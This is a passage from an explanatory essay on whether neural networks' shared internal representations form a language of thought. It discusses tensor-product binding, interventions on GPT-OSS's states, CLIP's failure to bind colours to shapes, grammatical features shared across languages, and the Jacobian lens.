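(0.48 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.8, 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.8) = (0.8, 0.6)

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that models of this kind only simulate composition, because the original elements lose their identity in the product and the models therefore lack role-filler independence. This is strict, given that the cat can be recovered exactly. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani propose identifying a format by what the system can do with its representations. By that standard, a network that always recovers the cat differs little from one that stores the cat's vector unchanged.

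Human errors provide some evidence about roles and fillers. People who have seen several objects sometimes remember a feature of one as belonging to another, which shows that the features are still separable in memory. Someone who briefly sees a blue square and a red circle may also misperceive them as a red square and a blue circle, but this doesn't show that the features stay separable. As Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out, that error can happen while the visual system is still combining the features, and the finished representation could be a seamless whole. Researchers testing a network for separable features likewise have to swap them after the layer where the network combines them.

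In a format with *predicate-argument structure*, a predicate applies to an argument to form something true or false, as when "fly" applies to "pigs" in the false sentence "pigs fly". A single unit that switches on when John smokes would not qualify, because the representation itself must have this structure, not just its content. The structure also has to separate what a thought is about from what the thought attributes to it. "That spherical object is red" and "That red object is spherical" both describe an object as red and spherical, but the first picks it out by its shape and the second by its color.

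Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that object files make this distinction as well. If an object passes behind a screen and something emerges at the right place and time, the visual system treats it as the same object even if its colour has changed. The system uses position to pick out the object and only attributes colour to it. The division isn't fixed, because colour sometimes helps to pick out objects too.

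*Logical operators* are symbols such as "not", "and", "or" and "if", which work the same way whatever they are combined with. A thinker can infer B from "A or B" and "not A" whatever A and B are about, and even if A and B are maps. But it is easy to mistake other processes for logic. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a picture of a park without a rabbit can serve some of the same purposes as the sentence "there is no rabbit in the park", although no part of the picture means "not".

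Psychologists face this problem when they test children and animals. In one task, they hide a reward in one of two cups and show that one cup is empty. A child who picks the other cup may have reasoned "A or B; not A; so B", or may simply have avoided an empty cup. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with a reward in each pair. The experimenter again reveals one empty cup, so the other cup in that pair must hold a reward. A child who only avoids the empty cup still has three cups to choose from and no reason to prefer the certain one. Researchers still disagree about whether success on this task requires the concepts "or" and "not" or just the ability to imagine possibilities.

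A format has *inferential promiscuity* if its representations can be used for inference automatically and without natural language. People judging whether a conclusion is true are slower to reject a false one when it follows logically from the premises, even if they have been told to consider only how believable it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes this as a sign that quick, intuitive thinking is partly logical. Because the inference must not depend on natural language, a language model that writes out its reasoning in English gives weaker evidence of a language-like code than one that draws the conclusion within its layers.

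*Abstract conceptual content* is content without sensory detail. A symbol can stand for a bottle without representing any particular shape or colour, which a picture of a bottle can hardly do. To look for such content in object files, psychologists show people a picture inside one of two moving frames, remove it, and later show a word in one of the frames. People respond faster to the word "apple" if it appears in the frame that contained a picture of an apple. Related effects do not occur between things that are merely associated, such as bread and butter, so the frame's object file seems to store the category.

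The following observations would bear on whether a network's representations have these properties:

| Property | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | After the network has combined "brown" with "dog", researchers can replace "brown" and later layers still treat the animal as the same dog | Every change to the colour also disturbs the animal |
| Role-filler independence | A classifier trained to recognise dogs as chasers also recognises them as the animals that others chase | The network has an unrelated code for each animal in each role |
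| Predicate-argument structure | Researchers can change what the network attributes to an individual without changing which individual it is about | The network records only that "brown" and "dog" occurred together |
| Logical operators | The same component or direction reverses the truth of statements on any topic, including new ones | The network handles "not" differently for each topic |
| Inferential promiscuity | A fact inserted into the network's state affects many kinds of conclusion | The fact affects only one kind of question |
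| Abstract conceptual content | The state for "bottle" is the same for the word and for bottles of every shape, and nobody can recover the shape from it | The state varies with the bottle's appearance |

The experiments on shared representations described so far mostly concern the last row. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to the first row when they separately replaced the antonym operation, the word "small" and the output language. But the model was following an instruction to find an opposite, which is different from representing that some particular thing is small.

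### Pictures, maps and magnitudes

A code without these properties could have any of several other formats. *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (The Brains Blog, 2023) describes and disputes Fodor's test for pictures, which is that however a picture is cut up, each piece depicts part of the scene. Only some parts of a sentence are meaningful units. In "the dog chased the cat", "the dog" is one, but "dog chased the" is not. Fodor inferred that pictures have no logical form. According to Raftopoulos's *Object individuation by iconic content* (2020), he also held that picture-like representations cannot single out individual objects.

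The philosopher Piotr Kozak denies that every piece of a picture represents something. The Brains Blog agrees, giving the example of an arbitrary sliver of a portrait of Saint Augustine, in which a viewer can't recognise anything. On this view, pictures do have privileged parts, but these are determined by how people visually separate and identify objects rather than by grammar. If that is right, finding privileged parts in a network's representations would not be enough to show that the representations are language-like.

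Applying Fodor's test to a network also requires deciding what counts as a part. In LLaVA, the image encoder may have moved information between patches, so the vectors for the left half of a photograph may also carry information about the right half. Identifying parts is harder still when one vector represents a whole image or sentence. If deleting half of its numbers makes the entire content a little less precise, the remaining numbers don't represent half of the scene or half of the sentence, so the vector fails Fodor's test for pictures, but that doesn't make it language-like.

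Maps combine features of pictures and sentences. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, points out that many maps are compositional, meaning that their content follows by rule from which markers they use and where the markers are placed. A map-maker with a fixed set of markers can produce indefinitely many maps, and the markers need not resemble what they stand for. Maps can therefore be systematic and represent new situations.

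Camp disagrees with several philosophers who have concluded that maps are built like sentences, with markers as predicates that apply to places. She argues that sentence-like structure is digital (it works with separate elements), universal (it is not restricted to particular kinds of element), asymmetrical (the elements it combines play different roles) and recursive (it can apply again to its own results). She finds little evidence that maps have these features, and thinks their structure is holistic and has no hierarchy.

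A town map with ten markers is "holistic" in the sense that it fixes the distance and direction between all 45 pairs of markers. Adding a pub fixes ten more distances and directions, and moving the pub changes all ten. Someone can write that the pub is north of the church and leave everything else open, but on an ordinary map the pub has to go in a definite place. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that maps lack full role-filler independence for a related reason, because moving a marker changes the marker's own spatial content.

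So a network in which "Paris" and "Rome" can trade places might be using a map. To find out, researchers could change the represented position of one city and see whether the network's answers about its distance from all the others change to match. They could also check whether the network can represent that one city is north of another without specifying a distance. Camp confines her argument to physical maps, but she asked earlier, in *Thinking with maps* (2007), whether thought itself could occur in maps. Psychologists and animal behaviour researchers often attribute cognitive maps to people, rats, birds and even bees.

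In an analog format, a quantity is represented by a magnitude that varies with it, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer varies with temperature. Suppose that a mind or a network represents the number n by an internal magnitude that averages n but fluctuates, with a typical error of w × n. How easily it can tell n from m then depends on the difference between them relative to the combined error:

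d = |n − m| / (w √(n² + m²))

With a Weber fraction (w) of 0.2, discriminability (d) is 2.2 for both 10 and 20 and 20 and 40, because the ratio is the same. It is 0.34 for 10 and 11 and 0.17 for 20 and 21. The numerals "20" and "21", however, are no harder to tell apart than "10" and "11". An analog code in a network should therefore produce errors that depend on ratios, and raising the internal magnitude slightly should raise the network's estimates slightly. Similar vectors for neighbouring numbers would be weaker evidence of an analog code, because the words for those numbers also occur in similar sentences.

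### A code can be amodal without being language-like

People have an approximate sense of number that appears to work in this analog way. Without counting, they can judge whether a rapid series of beeps contained more beeps than a cluster contained dots. Their accuracy depends mainly on the ratio between the two numbers. Cognitive scientists widely believe that this sense represents quantities by analog magnitudes, a format that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list among the alternatives to a language of thought.

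The content of such a judgement is amodal, since "about twenty" belongs to neither sight nor hearing. It is harder to tell whether the vehicle is amodal too, because people could make the comparison with one magnitude for both senses or with two magnitudes that the brain converts between. A single magnitude is clearly possible. A network could have one unit whose activity rises with the number of items, whether they are dots or beeps. If every later layer got the number from this unit, a value produced by sounds could replace one produced by sights. The unit would then pass the strictest test for a shared code, even though it would have no separate constituents, no subject and predicate, and nothing that means "not". Showing that a network's code is amodal therefore doesn't show that it is language-like.

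In the psychologist Susan Carey's theory of the concepts that infants start with, object files are amodal but picture-like. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues disagree that they are picture-like, because they regard object files as sentences in a language of thought. But neither side treats "amodal but picture-like" as a contradiction.

Conversely, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that a language of thought could be specific to one modality, with one set of symbols and rules for vision and another for hearing. Object files may be an example, though an imperfect one, because some of the effects described above carry over between sight and sound.

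The visual system's descriptions of an object's parts are a better example. A person looking at a pine tree sees the needle as part of a branch and the branch as part of the tree. Experiments suggest that vision represents the shapes of parts separately from their arrangement. People judge two unfamiliar objects to be more alike if their parts are arranged the same way than if they merely have similar overall geometry. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take these findings to show that vision has discrete constituents and role-filler independence.

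The philosopher Ned Block argues that perception is picture-like and that language-like object representations appear only in visual working memory. Even if Block is right, a code confined to one modality can still have constituents and rules for combining them.

### Are the six properties symptoms or a definition?

Researchers could agree about which of the six properties a network has and still disagree about whether it has a language of thought. The properties might be symptoms of a language of thought, as a fever is a symptom of flu, or they might be what having one consists in.

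*The Best Game in Town* treats the properties as a cluster, so finding one makes the others more likely. Philosophers of science often explain such clusters by a common mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit that their original article didn't make clear whether the properties are symptoms or a definition, and that they are unsure. Their working hypothesis is that the properties are symptoms and that a deeper, still unknown fact explains why they occur together.

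If the six properties define a language of thought, then any network that has them has a language of thought, however its units produce them. If they are symptoms of one, a network could have all six and still lack the mechanism that produces them in minds. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that such a network would be like a language of thought without being the same kind of thing.

Other critics doubt that human thought has the properties in the first place. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that three of them fit people poorly:

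- If thoughts consist of discrete constituents that map simply onto words, it is surprising that children who can read are able to count the words in a spoken sentence but children who can't read are not.
- When Rissman and Lupyan asked people to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted on, without describing them in words, about 40% did not discover the rule in time. The others applied it more readily to typical agents, although a role that is independent of its fillers should not favour some of them.
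- Children under about five struggle to learn categories based on even the simplest logical rules. Adults find it hard to learn a rule such as "red or square, but not both".

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues relied partly on experiments in which adults learned invented words, such as "wudsy" for the tallest object that is either blue or green. Computer models with built-in "and", "or", "not" and "if" matched the adults' guesses better than models that compared each object with earlier examples. Lupyan responds that these experiments used shapes and colours that are easy to name. People find rules harder to learn when the features are difficult to put into words, so they may be getting help from their natural language.

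Replying to Lupyan on logic, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that people reason badly in systematic ways, but they attribute many of the errors to how the mind stores and uses beliefs rather than to the format of those beliefs. They add that the inner "or" need not behave exactly like the "or" of a logic textbook. This is a fair defence, since a calculator with a faulty memory could still use decimal numbers. But it also makes behaviour weaker evidence, because good reasoning can't establish that a mind has logical operators any more than bad reasoning can rule them out. Researchers can at least intervene in a network's internal states to find out what produces its behaviour, which is much harder with a person.

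Their reply does not directly address Lupyan's results on word counting and roles. Lupyan also suggests that people, like neural networks, may only simulate composition. If so, a standard strict enough to exclude the tensor product might exclude human thought too. This is a reason to treat role-filler independence as a matter of degree and to ask how much a network's representation of a dog changes with the dog's role.

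Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't specify how many of their six properties a format must have to count as language-like. They say that many of the properties, perhaps all, are not strictly necessary, and that some formats will be borderline cases. In practice, they accept fewer than six. For example, they call object files sentences in a language of thought, although they know of no research on whether object files contain logical operators.

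The six properties are not independent, so a network could not have just any four of them. As Quilty-Dunn and colleagues define them, predicate-argument structure requires discrete constituents and role-filler independence. Logical operators are themselves discrete constituents and also require role-filler independence. Only six of the 15 possible sets of four properties meet these requirements, and all six include both discrete constituents and role-filler independence. A network lacking either of those two could have at most three properties: the other one, inferential promiscuity and abstract content.

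Which of these properties a network has is therefore more informative than how many it has. A network with only abstract content and inferential promiscuity could apply its concepts widely while storing each thought as an unstructured whole. It would have a shared code, but not the combinatorial structure at the core of Fodor's hypothesis. A network with discrete constituents, role-filler independence, predicate-argument structure and abstract content would have a much better claim to a language of thought, even without logical operators such as "not" and "or". Those who regard the properties as symptoms could still ask what mechanism produced them. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn allowed in 1988 that a neural network might implement a language of thought.

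## Does the shared region record who did what to whom?

The sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts, so a network can distinguish them only if it also records which animal does the chasing. Cognitive scientists call the question of how it could do this the binding problem. Most of the experiments on sharing described so far moved a single concept, such as a book, a colour or an animal, so a network could pass them without recording how concepts relate to each other.

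Much research on the insides of neural networks treats a network's state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum can't represent a sentence. Suppose that the vector for cats is (1, 0) and the vector for dogs is (0, 1). The verb contributes the same amount to both sentences, so it makes no difference here:

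cats chase dogs: (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

dogs chase cats: (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

Addition ignores order. It would also confuse 4 − 7 with 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" with "if Q, then P".

A network could avoid this problem by learning a separate vector for every combination of noun and position, such as "cats as chasers" and "cats as chased". But 300 nouns in five positions would then require 1,500 vectors, compared with 305 if the network represented nouns and positions separately and had some way to combine them.

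### Binding by multiplication

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out one way to combine them using the tensor product, the multiplication that combined a cat with the role of chaser earlier. The products can fill a matrix, with a row for each number in the animal's vector and a column for each number in the role's vector. Smolensky calls the cats and dogs fillers and the positions they occupy roles. Suppose the role of agent (the chaser) is (1, 0) and the role of patient (the one chased) is (0, 1). The network binds each animal to its role by taking their tensor product, then adds the results. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a matrix.

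| Sentence | Agent with its role | Patient with its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (0, 0; 1, 0) | (0, 1; 0, 0) | (0, 1; 1, 0) |

The sums now differ. To find out who is chasing, a later layer can multiply each row of the matrix by the agent vector. For "cats chase dogs", this gives

(1 × 1 + 0 × 0, 0 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0)

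which is the vector for cats. The same calculation on the other matrix gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. Multiplying by the patient vector instead recovers the animal that gets chased.

The role vectors do not have to be at right angles. If the patient role were (0.6, 0.8), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would be (1, 0; 0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the agent vector would give (1, 0.6), a mixture of cats and dogs. But multiplying it by (1, −0.75) would give (1, 0), the vector for cats. A vector that isolates one role exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

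Real networks don't contain tidy matrices of ones and zeros. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow for an extra step that reshapes, turns and stretches the result:

state = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is a filler, each r is its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. The formula describes how a network's states are arranged. It doesn't imply that the network produces them by calculating tensor products, just as describing an orbit as an ellipse doesn't imply that the planet calculates its path. The formula also doesn't settle whether a filler inside such a state counts as a real constituent of a thought.

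### Replacing a network's states with a formula

McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks have this structure by trying to replace their states with the output of the formula. They began with small networks they had trained to manipulate lists of letters. Ten of these networks learned to reverse a list. In each, an encoder compressed a list such as "Q M Z" into one vector, from which a decoder wrote "Z M Q".

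The researchers took the letters as fillers and their positions as roles. They adjusted the numbers in the formula until its output was as close as possible to the encoder's vectors, then gave the decoder that output in place of the encoder's vectors. When each role specified a letter's position from both ends of the list, the decoder still reversed at least 99.98% of new lists correctly in each of the ten networks.

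This success was far from guaranteed. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the formula requires that

state(Q M Z) − state(Q S) + state(V S) = state(V M Z)

and a network is free to violate that. In fact, roles counted only from the left fitted the reversing networks poorly. So did a version in which every letter had the same role, which amounts to the plain sum that can't tell cats from dogs. But when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, the plain sum worked well. The method therefore doesn't find structure everywhere.

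They next applied it to seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They guessed that the vector at a full stop would summarise the sentence before it, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network got every word right at every layer they examined. It did just as well with vectors computed from the formula, with subject, verb and object as the roles.

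For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on a word's place in the sequence fitted the full-stop vectors much better than grammatical roles did. "The runner avoided the magician" and "the magician was avoided by the runner" describe the same event, but the runner comes near the start of the first sentence and at the end of the second. A vector that records word order contains enough information to determine who avoided whom, but a later layer would still have to work it out.

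At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the separate network reconstructed 96% of the complex sentences from the formula's vectors, compared with 71% from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the formula only approximately and that the formula removes the noise. But because they trained that network themselves, these experiments can't show whether the language models use the structure.

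### From lists to arithmetic, logic, code and language

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses it by studying GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in four domains. The table gives the model's accuracy before any intervention.

| Domain | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out a sum such as 7 + −6 × 3 | above 0.96 |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 0.76 |
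| Code | Predict the output of a short Python program | above 0.96 |
| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 0.94 |
| Language | Change a sentence from past to present tense | above 0.96 |
| Language | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | above 0.96 |

They replaced the model's states for the problem itself with vectors from the formula, at every token and in all 25 layers, and left the states for the fixed instructions unchanged. GPT-OSS then answered almost as accurately as before. The largest average gap in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

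In sentences, the best-fitting roles were grammatical positions, such as "adjective that modifies the object", and in code they were positions such as "second letter in the list x". Formulas fit better when each token's vector represented the earlier tokens and their roles as well as the token itself.

If the model uses this structure, changing one part of a state should change the answer accordingly. Suppose that the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues can move the cleverness to the lawyer with

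new state = old state − (clever ⊗ subject's adjective) + (clever ⊗ object's adjective)

where each bracket stands for the vector that the fitted formula gives for that pair. GPT-OSS then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". No word has entered or left the sentence, so a model that represented only a list of concepts would have nothing to change.

The researchers tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average 90.3% had the intended effect. Some of the results were as follows:

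| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in a calculation, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change which list a Python program uses | 96% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
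| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

For most edits that replaced a word or number, changing the vector at that token was nearly enough. Edits that moved something to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also changed the vectors of later tokens. GPT-OSS thus seems to represent a word's identity mostly at the word's own token, but its place in the structure across much of the sentence.

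One might suspect that these edits only moved words along a line. After all, roles based on word order had fitted the language tasks nearly as well as grammatical roles. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same move in the sequence but different moves in the grammar. Consider these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

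In both sentences, an edit can move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it describes the librarian. The librarian is the object of the first sentence but part of a phrase about the tutor in the second. If the edits concerned only word order, either edit would work on either sentence.

With prepositional phrases like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. With relative clauses ("the miner who the professor stops"), the right edit worked at least 98% of the time, but the wrong one also worked in up to 61% of cases. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical roles as well as word order, though not always separately.

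### Can a word take a role it has not had before?

A network could still have memorised "clever as subject's adjective" and "clever as object's adjective" as two unrelated items. The formula could fit such a network by storing them as unrelated items too. Philosophers have faced the same problem with people. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how minds and networks combine concepts, describes a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed.

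Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 possible sentences. One speaker might understand the sentences by knowing the 20 words and how to combine them, while another has learned 100 separate meanings. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. One way to test for systematicity is to introduce a new name in a single sentence, say "Zoe swims". Only the first speaker then has a way to understand "Zoe sings".

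McCoy and colleagues applied a version of this test to the formula. They left out certain pairs of fillers and roles when fitting it. For instance, they might fit it to many sentences containing "scientist", but none with "scientist" as the subject. They then tested whether the formula could predict the network's state for a sentence with "scientist" as the subject. It can do so only if the network represents "scientist" and "subject" consistently across their other combinations.

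They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose three letters in a six-letter list are in positions that are new to the formula. Someone who knew the positions of the other three letters, and which three letters remained, could arrange the remaining letters in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways and would guess correctly one time in six. For n new letter-position pairs, the chance is 1/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

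The formula did substantially better than that for all seven language models when they read lists and sentences. It also did so for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, so the evidence for separate roles and fillers is weaker for arithmetic. Among the small networks, the main exception was a transformer that had learned to alternate letters from the two ends of a list.

The results show that the network's states are systematic, but not that the network learns systematically. McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations from the formula but not from the network, and GPT-OSS had presumably read about scientists in every grammatical role. Kim and Linzen ran the harder test in 2020 by training networks on text in which some words, such as "hedgehog", appeared only as subjects. The networks often made mistakes when those words appeared as objects.

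The two findings are compatible. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that learns one vector for each word and only looks it up afterwards. Researchers have reported that its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen". But if the training text never mentioned queens, training would not have moved the vector for "queen" to the right place, however regular the other vectors were. A transformer does more than look up vectors, but it too might organise the combinations in its training data into a regular system and still fail on a new one.

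All of this evidence comes from English text. The researchers also chose the roles in advance and fitted a separate formula for each task and layer. The formulas for passive sentences and questions could therefore use different vectors for "subject", and formulas for French sentences or photographs could differ even more. The experiments are strong evidence that a language model can bind words to roles, but they do not by themselves show that one structure serves all languages and modalities.

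### The same event in English and in logical notation

Wu and colleagues' semantic hub experiments provide some evidence that structure carries over between formats. The experiments compared several kinds of input, including English sentences paired with a logical notation that marks each participant's role. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation labels Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme, the thing that changes hands.

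The models' vectors for a sentence and its logical form were more similar than those for mismatched pairs. Shared words could explain this, since in one example both the sentence and its logical form contain "Eleanor", "Evelyn" and "cake". So the researchers took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the logical form, which in this example made Evelyn the seller instead of Eleanor. The swapped and correct forms contain the same words, so if a model simply added up word vectors, the English sentence would be equally similar to both.

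In most of the models, the English sentence was still more similar to the correct version. This also held when Wu and colleagues shuffled the order of the statements in the notation, so the models weren't just matching the first name in one format with the first name in the other. The exception was BLOOM, which did little better than chance. Wu and colleagues call it arguably their weakest model and suggest that this way of representing meaning may come with greater capability.

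They also looked for roles at individual words, using the logit lens just before a name in a sentence to score the words "agent", "recipient" and "theme". Llama-3 almost always gave "agent" the highest score, whatever role the next name had. When they subtracted each word's average score, however, the correct role scored highest for all three roles. About half the sentences in this data were passive, so a model couldn't get the roles from word order alone. Llama-2 didn't show the pattern.

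The name-swap control is the most direct evidence so far that two formats share a record of who did what to whom. But both formats are text, and the notation takes its vocabulary from English. Wu and colleagues didn't intervene on these states, because the text before a name usually allows only one role to follow. The experiment doesn't show whether later layers use the similarity or how much of the structure it covers.

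### Grammar across languages

Grammar is one of the main ways languages mark who did what, so shared grammatical features could help a model bind words to roles in many languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features across 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and the multilingual Aya-23-8B.

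For each language, they trained classifiers to recognise grammatical properties, such as plural number, feminine gender or past tense, from the states at a middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

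The classifiers depended heavily on the shared features. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, average accuracy for Llama-3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

The features also affected the model's output. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers changed the activity of one feature at a time. This was often enough to turn a singular into a plural or the present tense into the past, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. But for some properties, changing one feature wasn't enough. The researchers often had to raise a feature's activity far above its normal level, and sometimes the model produced nonsense.

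A shared feature for "plural" is not enough to record sentence structure. "The parents near the car" and "the parent near the cars" each contain one singular noun and one plural noun, so a feature that records only whether a plural is present has the same value for both. But the first phrase needs "were" and the second needs "was", so a network has to represent *which* noun is plural to choose the right verb. Brinkmann and colleagues' classifiers were poorly suited to testing whether a network does this, because they worked on the sum of the vectors for all the words in a sentence.

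Brinkmann and colleagues cite two other studies that bear more directly on structure. Ferrando (2024) found that language models use consistent mechanisms across languages to make verbs agree with their subjects. Feng and colleagues (2024) used propositional probes, which are classifiers that extract whole propositions from a model's states instead of single concepts, and found that they also worked in Spanish. Both results suggest that languages share some of the binding as well as the vocabulary.

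### What CLIP shares between pictures and captions

For pictures and text, the best-known evidence suggests that the shared region does not record who did what to whom. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP often behaves as if a caption were an unordered "bag of words". For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it may score the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" higher than the correct one.

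Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked where in CLIP the information about which colour belongs to which shape goes missing. The image encoder or the text encoder might never record it, or both might record it in ways that don't match.

The researchers first repeated the earlier test on computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the properties swapped. They then trained simple linear classifiers to name the property of a particular object, such as the colour of the cube, from either the image vector or the caption vector alone. They tested these classifiers on combinations held out of the training data.

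| Scenes | Choosing the right caption | Reading the property from the image vector | Reading it from the caption vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, with positions varied) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

CLIP's scores in the first column of results are close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing, so it hardly distinguishes the two captions, although its image vector and its caption vector each contain nearly all the information needed to do so. In the second set of scenes, each property always appeared on the same side of the picture, so a classifier could have relied on position. The third set rules out that possibility.

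Koishigarina and colleagues give the chance level for their classifiers as 0.12 for two of the datasets and 0.25 for the other, based on the number of possible properties. These baselines are too low, because a classifier with information only about which two colours were in the scene could pick one and be right about half the time. The researchers also ran a better control, in which they trained versions of the encoders to recognise the colours without linking them to objects. Classifiers using these encoders scored 0.66 on images and 0.85 on captions. The high score for captions suggests that some binding information is hard to remove, but classifiers using CLIP's normal encoders still did clearly better.

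### How two codes can share a list but not its structure

An example shows how CLIP can bind properties within each modality and yet fail to match them. Suppose that the first two numbers of every vector list the concepts present, and the other two record how they go together. The image encoder uses the third number for this and the text encoder uses the fourth:

| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Picture of an orange square and a blue triangle | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) |
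| "an orange square and a blue triangle" | (1, 1, 0, 0.5) |
| "a blue square and an orange triangle" | (1, 1, 0, −0.5) |

An image classifier can read the arrangement from the third number, and a caption classifier can read it from the fourth. But when CLIP compares the picture with a caption, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. Both captions score 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the score doesn't favor either one.

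Koishigarina and colleagues tested a remedy of the same kind on CLIP. They left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the caption vectors, using correct captions and captions with swapped properties. CLIP then matched properties to objects considerably better, including on benchmarks of real photographs. In the example, the matrix would move the fourth number of each caption vector to the third place, so the right caption would score 2.25 and the wrong one 1.75.

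CLIP's training may explain why it doesn't learn this by itself. Few of the wrong captions the model must reject describe the same objects with their properties swapped. For a photo of a red car, "car" and "red" are usually enough to identify the right caption. Training therefore pushes the two encoders to match on which concepts are present much more strongly than on how those concepts fit together.

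By the standard of interchangeability, CLIP encodes which concepts are present in a code that pictures and captions at least partly share, but it encodes how those concepts are arranged in a separate code for each. The learned matrix translates between the separate codes, but it is not part of CLIP. A program that used CLIP to search for pictures by caption would find scenes with the right things in the wrong arrangement.

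Models such as LLaVA and Chameleon process pictures and text in the same layers, so they can combine the two kinds of structure at many more points than CLIP can. The earlier swaps of colours and animal sounds don't show whether these models do so, because those experiments didn't test which property the models matched to which item.

### Is the shared content structured or a list?

The evidence for structure is strongest within English text, where the edits to GPT-OSS's states changed its answers. Models also seem to share some structure between English and logical notation, and between some natural languages, but that evidence comes more from measuring similarity and reading information out than from swapping it. Researchers have shown mainly a shared list of concepts between pictures and text.

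This doesn't mean that the list is all there is. Pictures and sentences may share fillers but bind them to roles in different ways. Suppose that a network uses the same vectors for cats and dogs in both, but that for pictures it represents the agent by (0, 1) and the patient by (1, 0), the reverse of its code for text. A picture of cats chasing dogs then produces

cats ⊗ (0, 1) + dogs ⊗ (1, 0) = (0, 1; 1, 0)

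which is exactly the matrix that the text code uses for "dogs chase cats". An experiment that replaced only the vector for cats would find perfect agreement between the modalities, but a layer that had learned to read the agent from text would name the wrong animal.

Researchers could detect such a mismatch with the method that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer. They would fit the formula on sentences about one animal chasing another, use it to reverse the roles in the model's states for a picture of the chase, and ask the model which animal is running away.

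## Can the shared representations carry logic and serve any kind of reasoning?

A network could record that cats chase dogs and still be unable to reason much with that fact. Someone who thinks in a language of thought can also deny it, put it after an "if", and draw conclusions from it. Two of the six properties, logical operators and inferential promiscuity, cover these abilities.

The most extensive evidence on inferential promiscuity, the use of one representation for many kinds of conclusion, comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) drew on global workspace theory. The theory holds that specialised systems do most of the brain's work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small workspace that all of them can read. The researchers looked for something with that function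 in Claude, without taking a position on whether Claude has experiences.

### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put a conscious thought into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched for directions that make a model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later. The logit lens is a crude tool for this because it treats a middle layer's vector as if it were in the final layer's coordinates. Their Jacobian lens first converts the vector to those coordinates.

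To find the conversion, they measured how a tiny change in each number of a middle-layer vector h would change each number of the final vectors, at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates is called a Jacobian. They averaged the tables over many positions in a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × normalise(J h)

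Here W is the matrix that the network itself uses to turn a final vector into token scores.

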